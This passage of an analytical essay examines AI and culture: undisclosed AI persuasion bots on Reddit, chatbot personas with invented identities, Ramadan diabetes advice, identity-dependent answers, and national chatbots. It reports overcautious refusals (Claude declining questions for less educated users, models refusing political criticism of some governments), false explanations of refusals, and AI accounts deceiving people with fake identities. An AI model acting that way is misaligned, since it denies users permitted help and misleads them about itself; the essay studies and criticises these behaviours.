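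These figures come from an unpublished draft that hasn't been peer reviewed. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left more than half out of their analysis because the posts had since been deleted, which could have skewed the results. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of persuasion, and it doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted.

The results give little evidence that personal details or a familiar style make an AI more convincing. If the 478 remaining posts were divided evenly between the conditions, the personalised comments earned only about two more deltas than the generic ones. The community-aligned comments, which came closest to imitating members of the forum, did worst of the AI conditions. The cause may have been the model rather than the style, because a single fine-tuned model wrote those comments while a combination of three models wrote the others.

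The draft also never mentions the invented identities, the most controversial part of the experiment, and it doesn't compare comments that claimed one with comments that didn't. So the high success rates can't show that a false claim to be Black or to have survived rape persuaded people.

*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes a statement in which the researchers pointed out that people come to the forum to ask for arguments against their own views. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. The study's draft argues that such AI accounts could go unnoticed in online communities and that platforms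 need better ways to detect them.

One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the accounts had "literally said" things like "I am a black man", which were untrue. He also objected that the researchers had not asked the forum beforehand and had manipulated its members instead of just observing them. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

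The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the study's value and described its risks as minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers made a fuller apology, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and said they would neither publish the results nor use the data again. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university promised a stricter ethics review that would involve consulting online communities in advance.

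### What a claim of membership adds

The researchers were right that members of the forum had asked for arguments. An argument about teachers' pay is equally sound whoever makes it, and readers can check each step. But someone who says "I am a Black man" before criticising Black Lives Matter is also offering himself as evidence that people with his experience can hold this view. Readers have to take his word for that experience, and when a language model writes the sentence, both the man and his experience are made up.

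A commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought this made no difference, since everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym and the effect comes from the words. People on Reddit do lie about themselves, and sensible readers allow for that. But they still rely on most accounts of personal experience being honest, and a few researchers with a language model can produce as many false ones as they like.

Membership also suggests a shared stake. If a Marshallese neighbour gives the woman with diabetes bad advice, he may have followed it himself, and he will probably have to face her family afterwards. This gives her some reason to trust him more than a stranger. A chatbot that says "we islanders" implies that she has the same reason to trust it, but bad advice has no such consequences for the chatbot.

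Greeting or answering people in their language, by contrast, implies only that the speaker can use it, and a model that writes good Marshallese can. Hotel clerks learn greetings in guests' languages from a card, and few guests conclude that the clerk comes from their home town. An AI can therefore use a community's language and manners, but it should not lead people to believe that it has a life, faith or ancestry that it doesn't have. The test is what an ordinary listener in that setting would conclude about the speaker, and whether that conclusion is true. Adams's calls fail this test even though they contained no false sentences. Their failure is less serious than that of Liv's biography, because less depended on the false belief.

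A false claim can do good if, for example, a fictitious Marshallese nurse persuades the woman to check her blood sugar and her health improves. But she may also trust the nurse's next piece of advice, which could be wrong, and if she discovers the deception she may reject the good advice along with the bad. A chatbot can usually get the same benefit honestly. If Marshallese nurses have checked its answers, it can say so, which gives her a real reason to trust it. She should still examine what they recommend, since real members of a community can defraud it too.

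### "We", accents, prayers and role-play

A chatbot can say "we" when it speaks for an actual group. A clinic's assistant can say "we open at nine", and any assistant can say "let's look at your results". But a chatbot that says "in our culture, we respect our elders" is claiming to belong among people who were brought up that way. Translation can turn an acceptable "we" into this kind of claim. Marshallese, for example, has separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that excludes her, so a model translating from English has to use one or the other. Developers should ask a fluent speaker to check which one it uses.

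Accents are harder to judge because a synthetic voice has to have one. An Indian accent may make an English-speaking assistant easier for many Indians to understand, and by itself it implies no more about the assistant's origins than a regional voice on a satnav does. It implies more if the assistant also has an Indian name and mentions its childhood. Users can check whether the accent is only a way of speaking by asking the assistant where it comes from. If so, it will answer that it is a computer program with a voice chosen for clarity.

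Dialect needs more care than a standard language because outsiders seldom speak it and listeners often take it as a sign of belonging. A user who writes in dialect may well want a reply that sounds natural to her. But Attiah had not written in dialect when Liv told her to "spill the tea", and the phrase bothered her because it seemed inauthentic. An AI could avoid much of this problem by asking users what they prefer.

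Religious phrases range from ordinary politeness to statements of faith. Arabic speakers of several religions say *inshallah* ("God willing") about everyday plans, so a chatbot that uses it when discussing next week's appointment is following a convention. "May God heal you" is a normal response to illness in many languages, and leaving it out could seem cold. "I will pray for you" goes too far, because it promises something the chatbot will not do. The same sentence is fine if the user asks for help writing to a sick aunt, because the user is making the promise.

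The same rule allows a religious-guidance chatbot to quote scripture, explain how different schools interpret a passage and use the respectful titles that believers expect. If a mosque runs it, it can describe what "our imam" teaches, provided the imam does teach it. But it can't claim to have fasted for thirty years or prayed over the user's question. Many people want religious advice from someone whose training, office or way of life they respect, so a chatbot that presents itself as a priest or a fellow believer misleads them about whether they are getting it.

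Role-play the user requested is the easiest case to defend. Someone learning Marshallese who asks a chatbot to play a grandmother from Majuro won't be deceived when it talks about its grandchildren. She has agreed only to the role-play, so if she stops to ask whether the grandmother is real, or what to do about her own chest pain, the chatbot should drop the role or at least make clear which parts are invented. It also shouldn't use the role to sell her anything.

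Liv and Brian are harder to defend as fiction in the same way, because users had not asked for these biographies and Brian's story about the charity was supposed to explain how Meta had made the character. Meta did call them characters, and novelists invent Black grandfathers without deceiving anyone. But a novelist who claimed in an interview to have based his hero on 100 real retirees would be lying if he had never met them.

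### What an AI label can fix

Liv's profile was labeled "AI managed by Meta", and its photos carried small watermarks identifying them as AI-generated. Both Attiah and Morrow knew they were talking to an AI. The objection that the characters tricked people into thinking they were human therefore doesn't apply to users who noticed the label. Nobody has published figures on how many did, and a profile label is easy to forget during a long private conversation.

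People can't be expected to recognise AI comments without a label. According to the Zurich draft, members of r/changemyview never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have kept their suspicions to themselves, but over four months nobody exposed the accounts by recognising their style. A clear label would have removed the worst deception by making the claim "I am a Black man" absurd.

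Knowing the truth may not undo the influence. In the small headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, disclosure lowered the chatbot's ratings but had no clear effect on its influence. But the experiment concerned hidden data rather than a false identity, so it is only indirect evidence about labels. A better experiment would give two groups the same advice, one from a chatbot with an invented shared background and the other from a chatbot without one, and show the AI label to half of each group. If the invented background still increased trust among people who had seen the label, the label would not be enough.

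A label also corrects only the belief it addresses. If Adams's calls had opened with "this message uses AI", listeners might have assumed that a computer had dialled the number and still believed that he spoke Mandarin. They needed to hear that he had not spoken the words himself. Brian's claim to draw on the lives of 100 retirees is compatible with being an AI, and the label may even have made the claim more believable, because people know that developers build such systems from human material. An older Black user could not have learned from the words "AI managed by Meta" that no retirees had taken part. To correct that belief, Meta would have had to remove the story or say plainly that it was invented.

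## May the facts or the advice change with the user's culture?

A chatbot that never pretends to share its users' background may still give people from different cultures different answers to the same question. Some of these differences are useful. A Muslim with diabetes who plans to fast during Ramadan needs different advice from someone who eats three meals a day. But if the chatbot also plays down the dangers of fasting because she is Muslim, she will be less well informed than other patients.

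Four parts of an answer can vary independently. The facts stated are its claims, such as that too much insulin can make a person pass out. The facts selected are the ones it includes, out of all those it could have. The advice is what it recommends, and the values assumed are the priorities that make this advice sensible, for instance that staying healthy matters more than observing a fast. An answer can mislead through its choice of facts even if every statement in it is true. It can also get all the facts right and recommend something that only suits people with different priorities from the user's.

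### Four replies to someone who plans to fast

Suppose Salma, who has type 1 diabetes, writes to a health chatbot three weeks before Ramadan. She says she is going to fast and asks how to manage her diabetes. Her body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so she injects a long-acting dose once a day and a rapid-acting dose with each meal. During the fast, she will not eat or drink between suhoor, the meal before dawn, and iftar, the meal at sunset.

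While she fasts, her long-acting insulin keeps working and can push her blood sugar too low (hypoglycaemia). A large iftar can then push it too high. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting* cites a survey of 13 countries in which 42.8% of people with type 1 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days, and fewer than half of the patients on insulin adjusted their dose.

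The chatbot could reply in four ways.

- Reply 1 ignores the fast. "People with type 1 diabetes should eat regular meals and match their insulin to the carbohydrate in each one. Have breakfast, lunch and dinner at about the same time every day, and carry glucose tablets."
- Reply 2 plans around the fast and states the risk in full. "Please see your diabetes team before Ramadan. Fasting is riskier with type 1 than with type 2. Your blood sugar could fall dangerously low, and you could develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. Doctors score each patient's risk and strongly advise people with a high score not to fast. Islam exempts people whose health is at risk, and an imam can explain what you could do instead, such as feeding the poor. If you do fast, never stop your long-acting insulin. Doctors often reduce it by 20% to 40% and move it to iftar, and reduce the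 rapid-acting dose at suhoor by 25% to 50%, but your team must set your doses. Check your blood sugar at suhoor, several times during the day, at iftar, two hours later and whenever you feel unwell. Checking it and injecting insulin don't break the fast. If it drops below 70 mg/dL, break the fast and take sugar at once, even if sunset is ten minutes away. Also stop if it goes above the limit your team has set, or if you feel ill."
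- Reply 3 softens the risk to avoid offence. "Ramadan Mubarak! Fasting is a beautiful act of worship, and many people with diabetes complete the month safely. It can even improve the body's response to insulin. Have a nourishing suhoor, drink plenty of water at night and listen to your body."
- Reply 4 uses religious authority to settle the choice. "The Quran exempts the sick from fasting. God does not want you to harm yourself, so a good Muslim with your condition must not fast. You need not think about it any further."

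The medical content of reply 2 follows current guidance. The dose reductions and the limit of 70 mg/dL come from *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* (Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement by doctors from several Arab countries. The score comes from *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*, by Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, who developed it for the International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan alliance. It adds up points for factors such as the type of diabetes, past hypoglycaemia and heavy physical work, and a total above 6 means high risk. Patients lose half a point if they wear a continuous glucose monitor and gain a point if nobody has taught them how to fast safely, so Salma can lower her score a little by preparing. The checking times, and the assurance that checks and insulin don't break the fast, come from Beyond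 Type 1's *Fasting Safely for Ramadan With Type 1 Diabetes*. *Improving knowledge on the management of diabetes mellitus during Ramadan* describes *fidya*, the meals or money that people who can't fast give to the poor for each missed day.

| Reply | Facts stated | Facts selected | Advice | Values assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ignores the fast | True | Nothing about fasting | Eat three meals a day | The fast doesn't matter |
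| 2: Plans around it | True | The dangers, the exemption and the precautions | See the team, then decide; follow a plan if fasting | Her health and her faith both matter to her |
| 3: Softens the risk | True of some people with diabetes | No hypoglycaemia, no ketoacidosis, no point at which to stop | Fast, with few precautions | Pleasing her matters more than warning her |
| 4: Uses religious authority | Exemption true, prohibition overstated | No medical reasons and no plan | Don't fast | A religious ruling ends the discussion |

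### Why only the second reply works

Reply 2 gives very different advice from reply 1 because Salma will be fasting, not because the medicine is different for Muslims. Tom, an atheist with type 1 diabetes, might plan to go without food and drink from dawn to sunset for a month to raise money for charity. He should hear about the same dangers, dose reductions and stopping points as Salma, but he doesn't need to hear about the religious exemption or be reassured that a finger-prick test won't break his fast. If a chatbot warned Tom about ketoacidosis but not Salma, it would be changing the substance of its reply because of who she is.

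Reply 1 contains nothing false, but if Salma fasts anyway, she may take her usual insulin on an empty stomach. Telling her flatly not to fast would be only slightly better. According to *Recommendations for the management of diabetes during Ramadan*, doctors once considered such patients unable to observe Ramadan, which frustrated the patients and cut them off from their families. Orabi and colleagues warn that discouraging patients can damage their trust and leave them to fast without medical help. Polat, Tunç Karaman and colleagues (2026), in *Association between the 2026 IDF-DAR risk category and Ramadan fasting intention*, surveyed 488 adults with diabetes, most with type 2, at a Turkish clinic. Of the 163 at high risk, 34 (20.9%) intended to fast for the rest of Ramadan. They answered before they learned their risk score, so some might have changed their minds, but a doctor can't assume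 that all would.

Reply 3 hides what Salma most needs to know. *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?* cites one study in which up to 18% of patients with type 1 diabetes had hypoglycaemia during Ramadan and most of them kept fasting. In another study, 75% of participants avoided breaking the fast near iftar even when their blood sugar was low. A patient with low blood sugar needs a clear instruction to break the fast. "Listen to your body" is also poor advice for her because, as Orabi and colleagues point out, fasting can mask some symptoms. The reply deceives her through misleading presentation, and its politeness makes the deception harder to notice. It is also condescending, since it treats a Muslim as someone who can't discuss the risks of her own religious practice.

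Reply 4 steers Salma towards the safer choice, so its fault is easier to miss. Its first sentence is true, and reply 2 mentions the exemption too. But Afandi and colleagues match religious guidance to the medical score. Fasting remains obligatory for patients with 0 to 3 points. It is preferred for the middle group, though they may be excused, and Islamic rulings support an exemption above 6 points. The chatbot has not worked out Salma's score, and an exemption would not forbid her to fast. The chatbot also holds no religious office. By telling her that a good Muslim must not fast, it uses her faith to stop her weighing the matter, and it leaves her without a plan if she decides to fast anyway. Telling her that a true believer would trust God and fast would be wrong in the same way, and the outcome would probably be worse.

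### Do language models keep the facts constant?

Salma told the chatbot about her fast. In most conversations, the cues to the user's culture are fainter and the question has nothing to do with that culture, so the answer should stay the same. Kearney, Binns and Gal tested whether it stays the same in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). They used two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion.

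The researchers took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from an existing dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region. They placed each conversation before each question they had written, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for American government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each needed a yes, a no or a number, and the researchers designed them so that the user's identity should not affect the answer. A doctor checked that the medical questions met this requirement.

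The answers varied in all five fields. Llama 3 responded differently to Black and White users on slightly under half of the medical questions. Both models changed their answers to at least half the questions in some fields depending on the user's religion or region of birth or residence. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and more likely to get politically conservative answers to factual questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit. They suggested lower salaries to most non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, though no average gap was much more than $400.

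These percentages make the changes sound more alarming than they are. With 8,011 conversations for every question, a very small difference can be statistically significant, and about one question in twenty would pass the test by chance. In the fields with yes-or-no questions, the average shifts that Kearney and colleagues plot for gender and ethnicity are roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would change a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52%. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. A small bias can still matter in a service with millions of users, but it doesn't amount to telling each group different facts.

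The study also can't show what the models reacted to. Many of the earlier conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so some people may have stated their identity or politics outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the study can't separate ethnicity from region. Research on dialect alone has had mixed results. Kearney and colleagues cite one study in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who tweeted in African American English, and another in which dialect had no significant effect on suggestions about where to live or study.

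An earlier experiment found larger effects from blunter cues. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question. On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English than when they saw no biography. Nationality mattered less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, the only significant drop by country was Claude's for users from Iran.

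Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions for other users. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused to discuss subjects including anatomy, women's health, nuclear power and Judaism.

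These models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the biographies, many of them written by a language model, were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but a chatbot with memory may already have personal details from earlier conversations.

### Agreeing with an identity

None of this is necessarily sycophancy. A model that gives a villager a wrong answer about physics isn't telling her what she wants to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not she is right. To rule out ignorance, its experiments count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has expressed no opinion. Reply 3 differs slightly from both, because the chatbot would be agreeing with a view it had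 attributed to Salma, who never claimed that fasting was safe.

The best evidence against this worry comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which compared two models' answers on political topics with and without records of a user's earlier conversations. Having the records made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the user's demographics. But when the model could infer the user's political views very accurately from the records, its answers leaned a quarter to half a point further towards those views on the rating scale. This suggests that models agree more when they know a person's opinions, and that knowing her group adds little. However, the study covered only two models and one subject, so its findings may not hold for religion or medicine.

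Kearney and colleagues' results are also hard to explain as flattery alone. More conservative answers for older users fit a common stereotype of their beliefs. But both models gave more conservative answers to Black users than to White users, the reverse of how those groups tend to vote in the United States.

*I Am Not Them* (2024) found that models assigned a cultural identity promoted that culture's values and rejected the values of other groups up to three times as strongly. But the experiment assigned these identities to the models, not to users. A model that plays a Korean well may or may not flatter Korean users, and only an experiment that varies the user's identity can settle the question.

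*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes such an experiment. The model is given a question that invites inappropriate agreement, with no earlier conversation. The prompt includes either no information about the user, a one-paragraph description of the person the question is aimed at, or a description of somebody else. If both descriptions increase agreement equally, the model is reacting to having a profile at all, and Salma's chatbot would need a general correction to how the model uses profiles. If only the matching description increases agreement, the model is reacting to that particular identity, and the chatbot would need checks for each community it serves.

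### When the culture is wrong

A chatbot that infers a user's cultural identity can also get it wrong. Fátima is a common name among Portuguese Catholics, after a famous shrine. If a Fátima with type 1 diabetes asks during Ramadan what to eat before a morning run, a chatbot that relies on her name could assume she is fasting and explain suhoor, the meal before dawn. Siddhesh Pawar and colleagues called this problem "presumed cultural identity" in the title of their 2025 paper on how names shape language models' answers.

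A name is only one cue, and other cues may give different results, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) likewise distinguishes advice a model writes under a cultural persona from advice it writes in the culture's language. A developer who tests a chatbot with Muslim names and finds no change has therefore learned little about how it treats users who write in Arabic or mention a mosque.

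Models that process images make a similar mistake when they infer a person's culture from the surroundings. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how models label people shown against different cultural backgrounds. Molmo-7B gave the person the cultural identity of the background 43% of the time, the lowest rate among the models. When the background was religious, models kept the label they had given the person alone in only 32% to 45% of cases. Such a model could label a tourist photographed outside a temple as a worshipper.

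Even when a chatbot guesses a user's culture correctly, the user may not do what is typical in that culture. In Polat and colleagues' survey, only 36.5% of the Turkish patients intended to fast for the rest of Ramadan, so a chatbot that assumed they all did would have been wrong about most of them.

This is stereotyping, the treatment of an individual as a typical member of a group, and it differs from manipulation. Suppose Bikash, the Nepali construction worker, is a Christian, and his money-transfer app wishes him a happy Dashain. The app has stereotyped him, but it hasn't tried to bypass his reasoning. Better cultural knowledge would correct this mistake, but it may make manipulation worse. In the version where the assistant asked what kind of son he was, accurate knowledge of his religion and family would have made its pressure more effective.

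Stereotyping does harm even when no one intends to manipulate. It can insult people or deny them help, as when Claude decided that a villager had no use for a technical answer. Stereotyping is also manipulative when a company learns that a stereotype is false of many customers but keeps using it because it sells.

### Inferring, asking and letting the user choose

A chatbot can infer a user's culture, ask her about it, or let her specify it in a setting. Inference requires no effort from her, and for small matters it is usually fine. If the chatbot wrongly guesses from her spelling that she measures blood sugar in mmol/L rather than mg/dL, she will see the mistake and correct it. She can't do that with reply 3, because she doesn't know that another user got a warning. The case for inference weakens as adaptations become harder to notice and wrong guesses become more harmful.

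Asking works best when the question is about the fact that matters. A diabetes chatbot should ask Fátima whether she will be fasting, not whether she is a Muslim, and it should ask Tom the same question. If it asks only people with Muslim names, it has already inferred their religion, and some of them will reasonably wonder why it singled them out. A clinic's chatbot could ask everyone with diabetes one neutral question, such as whether they ever go without food for religious or other reasons. Too many questions would annoy people, so it should ask only when the answer would change the advice.

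Asking also reveals values that no profile contains. Salma may want to fast the whole month, or only a few days with her family, or she may hope someone will tell her she doesn't have to. Polat and colleagues recommend that doctors ask high-risk patients why they intend to fast, explain which items raised their score, and record a plan that covers medicines, glucose checks, warning symptoms and when to stop fasting. A chatbot can prepare a patient for that conversation.

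A setting saves the user from answering the same question every week. It should show what the system has recorded, let her change or delete it, and let her limit where it applies. She may want the chatbot to consider her religion when it plans meals but not when it answers questions about contraception or the news. Settings also go out of date, and religion is sensitive information to leave on a shared family phone, so the chatbot should work properly when the field is empty.

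Deleting a profile entry doesn't stop a model from inferring the same information. Kearney and colleagues cite research which found that a user's likely age, gender and ethnicity could be read from the internal state of Llama 2, an earlier chatbot model, during a conversation. If Salma removes "Muslim" from her profile and the model infers it again from her greeting, the deletion hasn't changed the answers she gets. A provider that offers such control should therefore check that answers change, or stay the same, when users expect them to.

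### Is "the same substance" an illusion?

All of this depends on an answer having a substance that can stay the same while other things vary. So does OpenAI's rule that localisation may not alter the substance or balance of the facts. A sceptic could reply that no selection of facts is neutral. Even reply 2 leaves out nearly everything that doctors know about diabetes, and somebody had to decide what to keep. A reply could say that up to 18% of patients had hypoglycaemia or that at least 82% did not, and the choice affects how dangerous fasting sounds.

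The medical literature on Ramadan partly supports the sceptic. Orabi and colleagues argue that the risk calculator rests largely on expert opinion and often overestimates danger, and their panel agreed that fasting does not increase illness or death among people with diabetes who manage it with basic care. Afandi and colleagues consider the calculator well supported by patient studies and call fasting unsafe for anyone in the high-risk group. The two groups also describe the same Bangladeshi study differently. Afandi and colleagues report that 71% of patients fasted despite a high-risk classification, with few complications, while Orabi and colleagues write that 71% of moderate- and high-risk patients fasted safely. Both groups consist largely of doctors who work in Muslim countries, so this isn't a dispute between medicine and Islam. *Validation of the IDF-DAR risk assessment tool for Ramadan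 fasting* adds a review that found complications among high-risk patients only minimally more common in Ramadan than at other times.

The sceptic is right that no selection of facts is neutral, but some selections are still better than others. Every map leaves out most of the landscape, but a map for sailors that leaves out the rocks is a bad one. The standard for an adapted answer can be that it leaves out no fact that could reasonably change what the person decides or does.

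A workable rule is to ask whether a competent adviser from the user's culture would consider an omission important. The adviser must be competent because a well-meaning person may not know the blood sugar level at which to stop fasting. She should come from the user's culture because outsiders often miss what matters. A doctor who knew nothing about Islam might not think to mention that injecting insulin doesn't break the fast, and a patient who believed it did might skip her dose.

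The rule gives clear results for Salma. Despite their differences, both groups of doctors want patients to know the risks and when to break the fast. Even Orabi and colleagues, who object to scaring patients off, write that hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis are significantly more likely with type 1 diabetes than with type 2. So reply 3, which flatters Salma's culture, fails by the standards of the people it was meant to avoid offending. Reply 1, which ignores her culture, also fails, because any of these doctors would consider the fast itself material.

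When competent advisers disagree, their disagreement may matter to the user's decision. The chatbot could fairly tell Salma that some specialists advise nearly everyone at high risk not to fast, while others think many such patients can fast with close supervision. It should not pick the milder opinion for Muslims and the stricter one for Tom.

The rule depends on finding real advisers. A developer who asks a language model to imagine a Muslim endocrinologist will get whatever the model associates with the phrase, and models have a poor record of reproducing the views of particular cultures. Deciding who counts as competent also takes judgement, and two advisers from the same country may belong to different schools of law or medicine.

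A harder case for the rule arises in cultures where even good doctors customarily keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient. A chatbot still may not withhold it there, because the rule depends on whether the fact is material, not on whether an adviser would disclose it. Doctors who hide a fatal diagnosis usually do so because it would change everything for the patient, which shows that it is material. The patient can still ask not to be told, or ask that her daughter hear the news first. A chatbot can respect that request when she makes it, but it can't infer the request from signs of her culture, such as her surname.

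## Who may speak for a culture: the user, the community or the state?

The rule about competent advisers leaves open who chooses them. For Salma's chatbot, a hospital could ask its own doctors and a mosque could suggest an imam. When a whole country gets its own chatbot, the government may want to choose the advisers. Its choice would affect everyone who uses the chatbot, including people who disagree with the government about what their culture is.

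### National versions of ChatGPT

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). The company presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

The pilot for Estonian students follows the local curriculum, which involves political choices such as how to teach the country's history. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government denies, and Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority. A student from that minority should get the same facts about 1940 as her classmates. If she asks why the Russian government disagrees, the chatbot should explain its claim and the evidence against it. Her parents can read the curriculum,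 complain about it and vote against the government that approved it.

The ChatGPT version planned for the United Arab Emirates raises harder questions. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on it with G42, an Emirati AI company. OpenAI officials told him they were designing it for use by the country's government. Unnamed sources said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person who worked on the project made the most serious claim, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to do so.

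G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. An investment company backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote that OpenAI was seeking another $50 billion. These ties give OpenAI a reason to please the Emirati government, but they are not evidence that it has changed any answers to do so.

Eight months later, public reports still do not show whether the Emirati version is in use or how it answers political questions. For now, only its reported aims can be compared with OpenAI's written rules.

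### Do the Emirati aims fit OpenAI's rules?

OpenAI published its localisation rules on the same day as Albergotti's article. Some of them are "red lines" for every use of its models. These prohibit, among other things, persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, large-scale exclusion and the erosion of people's participation in civic life.

Other rules cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. One of them is that localisation may not change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission in one of these products, the chatbot must state in each response the type of information removed and the reason, though not the information itself. It must also identify anything added.

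| Reported aim | Who told Albergotti | In a consumer chatbot | In a tool for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency in the local dialect | Unnamed people | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speech restrictions | Unnamed people | Allowed where the law requires them, with a notice each time | The duty to give notice may not apply |
| A political line that matches the monarchy's | One unnamed person | Not allowed, because it changes the balance of facts | Unclear, though the red lines apply |

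The last column matters because a tool for Emirati officials is not, on an ordinary reading, a product that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. Some political slant in such a tool would be harmless, since an official who asks for a speech defending government policy knows whose view it expresses. But if a ministry put the same version on its public website, a resident asking about labour law could get the government's view without knowing it. The red line against manipulation would still apply, but people disagree about what counts as manipulation. OpenAI could close the gap by applying its rule about facts wherever the public uses its models, whoever runs the service.

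According to Albergotti, OpenAI will also continue to offer the global version of ChatGPT in the Emirates, adjusted to local law. He gives the example of a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. The user would at least know to look elsewhere.

A notice works less well for slant than for omissions. Suppose someone asks about a minister's record, and the chatbot lists five successes and one failure when an independent observer would list three of each. Every item may be true, and nobody has deleted anything that a notice could mention. The company also can't announce a restriction it doesn't know about. If a model learned during training to avoid a subject, there may be no rule for the notice to describe.

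### Refusals to criticise governments

An experiment in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that some models have learned this sort of restraint. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, is a group of outside experts who review Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 its researchers sent seven requests in English to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

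Two requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The other two were for a violent limerick and an argument that violence against the leader or institution was justified.

The researchers made each request about four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, in each of ten places, and repeated it five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Excluding some technical failures, the researchers collected 13,524 answers. They sent the requests from an internet address in Australia,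 where people may legally criticise all of these governments.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows how much these rates varied among eight of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
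| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models treated the two groups almost exactly alike, so the gap is not an unavoidable result of building a language model.

The laws can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above at least one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey enforces its speech laws, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan that the researchers requested. The models may have reacted to how sensitive a subject seemed, or to the danger for protesters, rather than to the law.

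The Board could not establish the cause. It suggests that weak tendencies may come from training data and that more consistent ones probably come from the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It also can't rule out deliberate restrictions.

The models' own explanations do not help, and some were false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The explanation was no more reliable than Liv's story about its developers, and a user who read it would wrongly believe that the policy was neutral. OpenAI's promise to label omissions has the same problem, because a model that writes its own labels may give false reasons. The labels would have to come from the company's records of what it has restricted.

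When the researchers asked for opinions, the models refused equally often for both groups (41%). When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. These findings are compatible because many of the answers against protesting in the restrictive places were warnings rather than praise. Of those 232 answers, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) in the permissive places.

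Whether protesters have good reasons and whether protesting is dangerous are separate questions, and a plain "no" merges them. Someone in Riyadh would certainly want to know that a protest could put her in prison, but an answer that respected her judgement would also give her the protesters' reasons. DeepSeek-V3 is harder to excuse as merely cautious, since it sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them.

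The Board tested the models directly, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters off, so people who use finished chatbots may get different answers. It also wrote only seven requests, and companies have released newer models since March. The study supports the narrow conclusion that in early 2026, some widely used models were less willing to help someone in Brisbane criticise the king of Thailand than the king of England.

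### How state media gets into the training data

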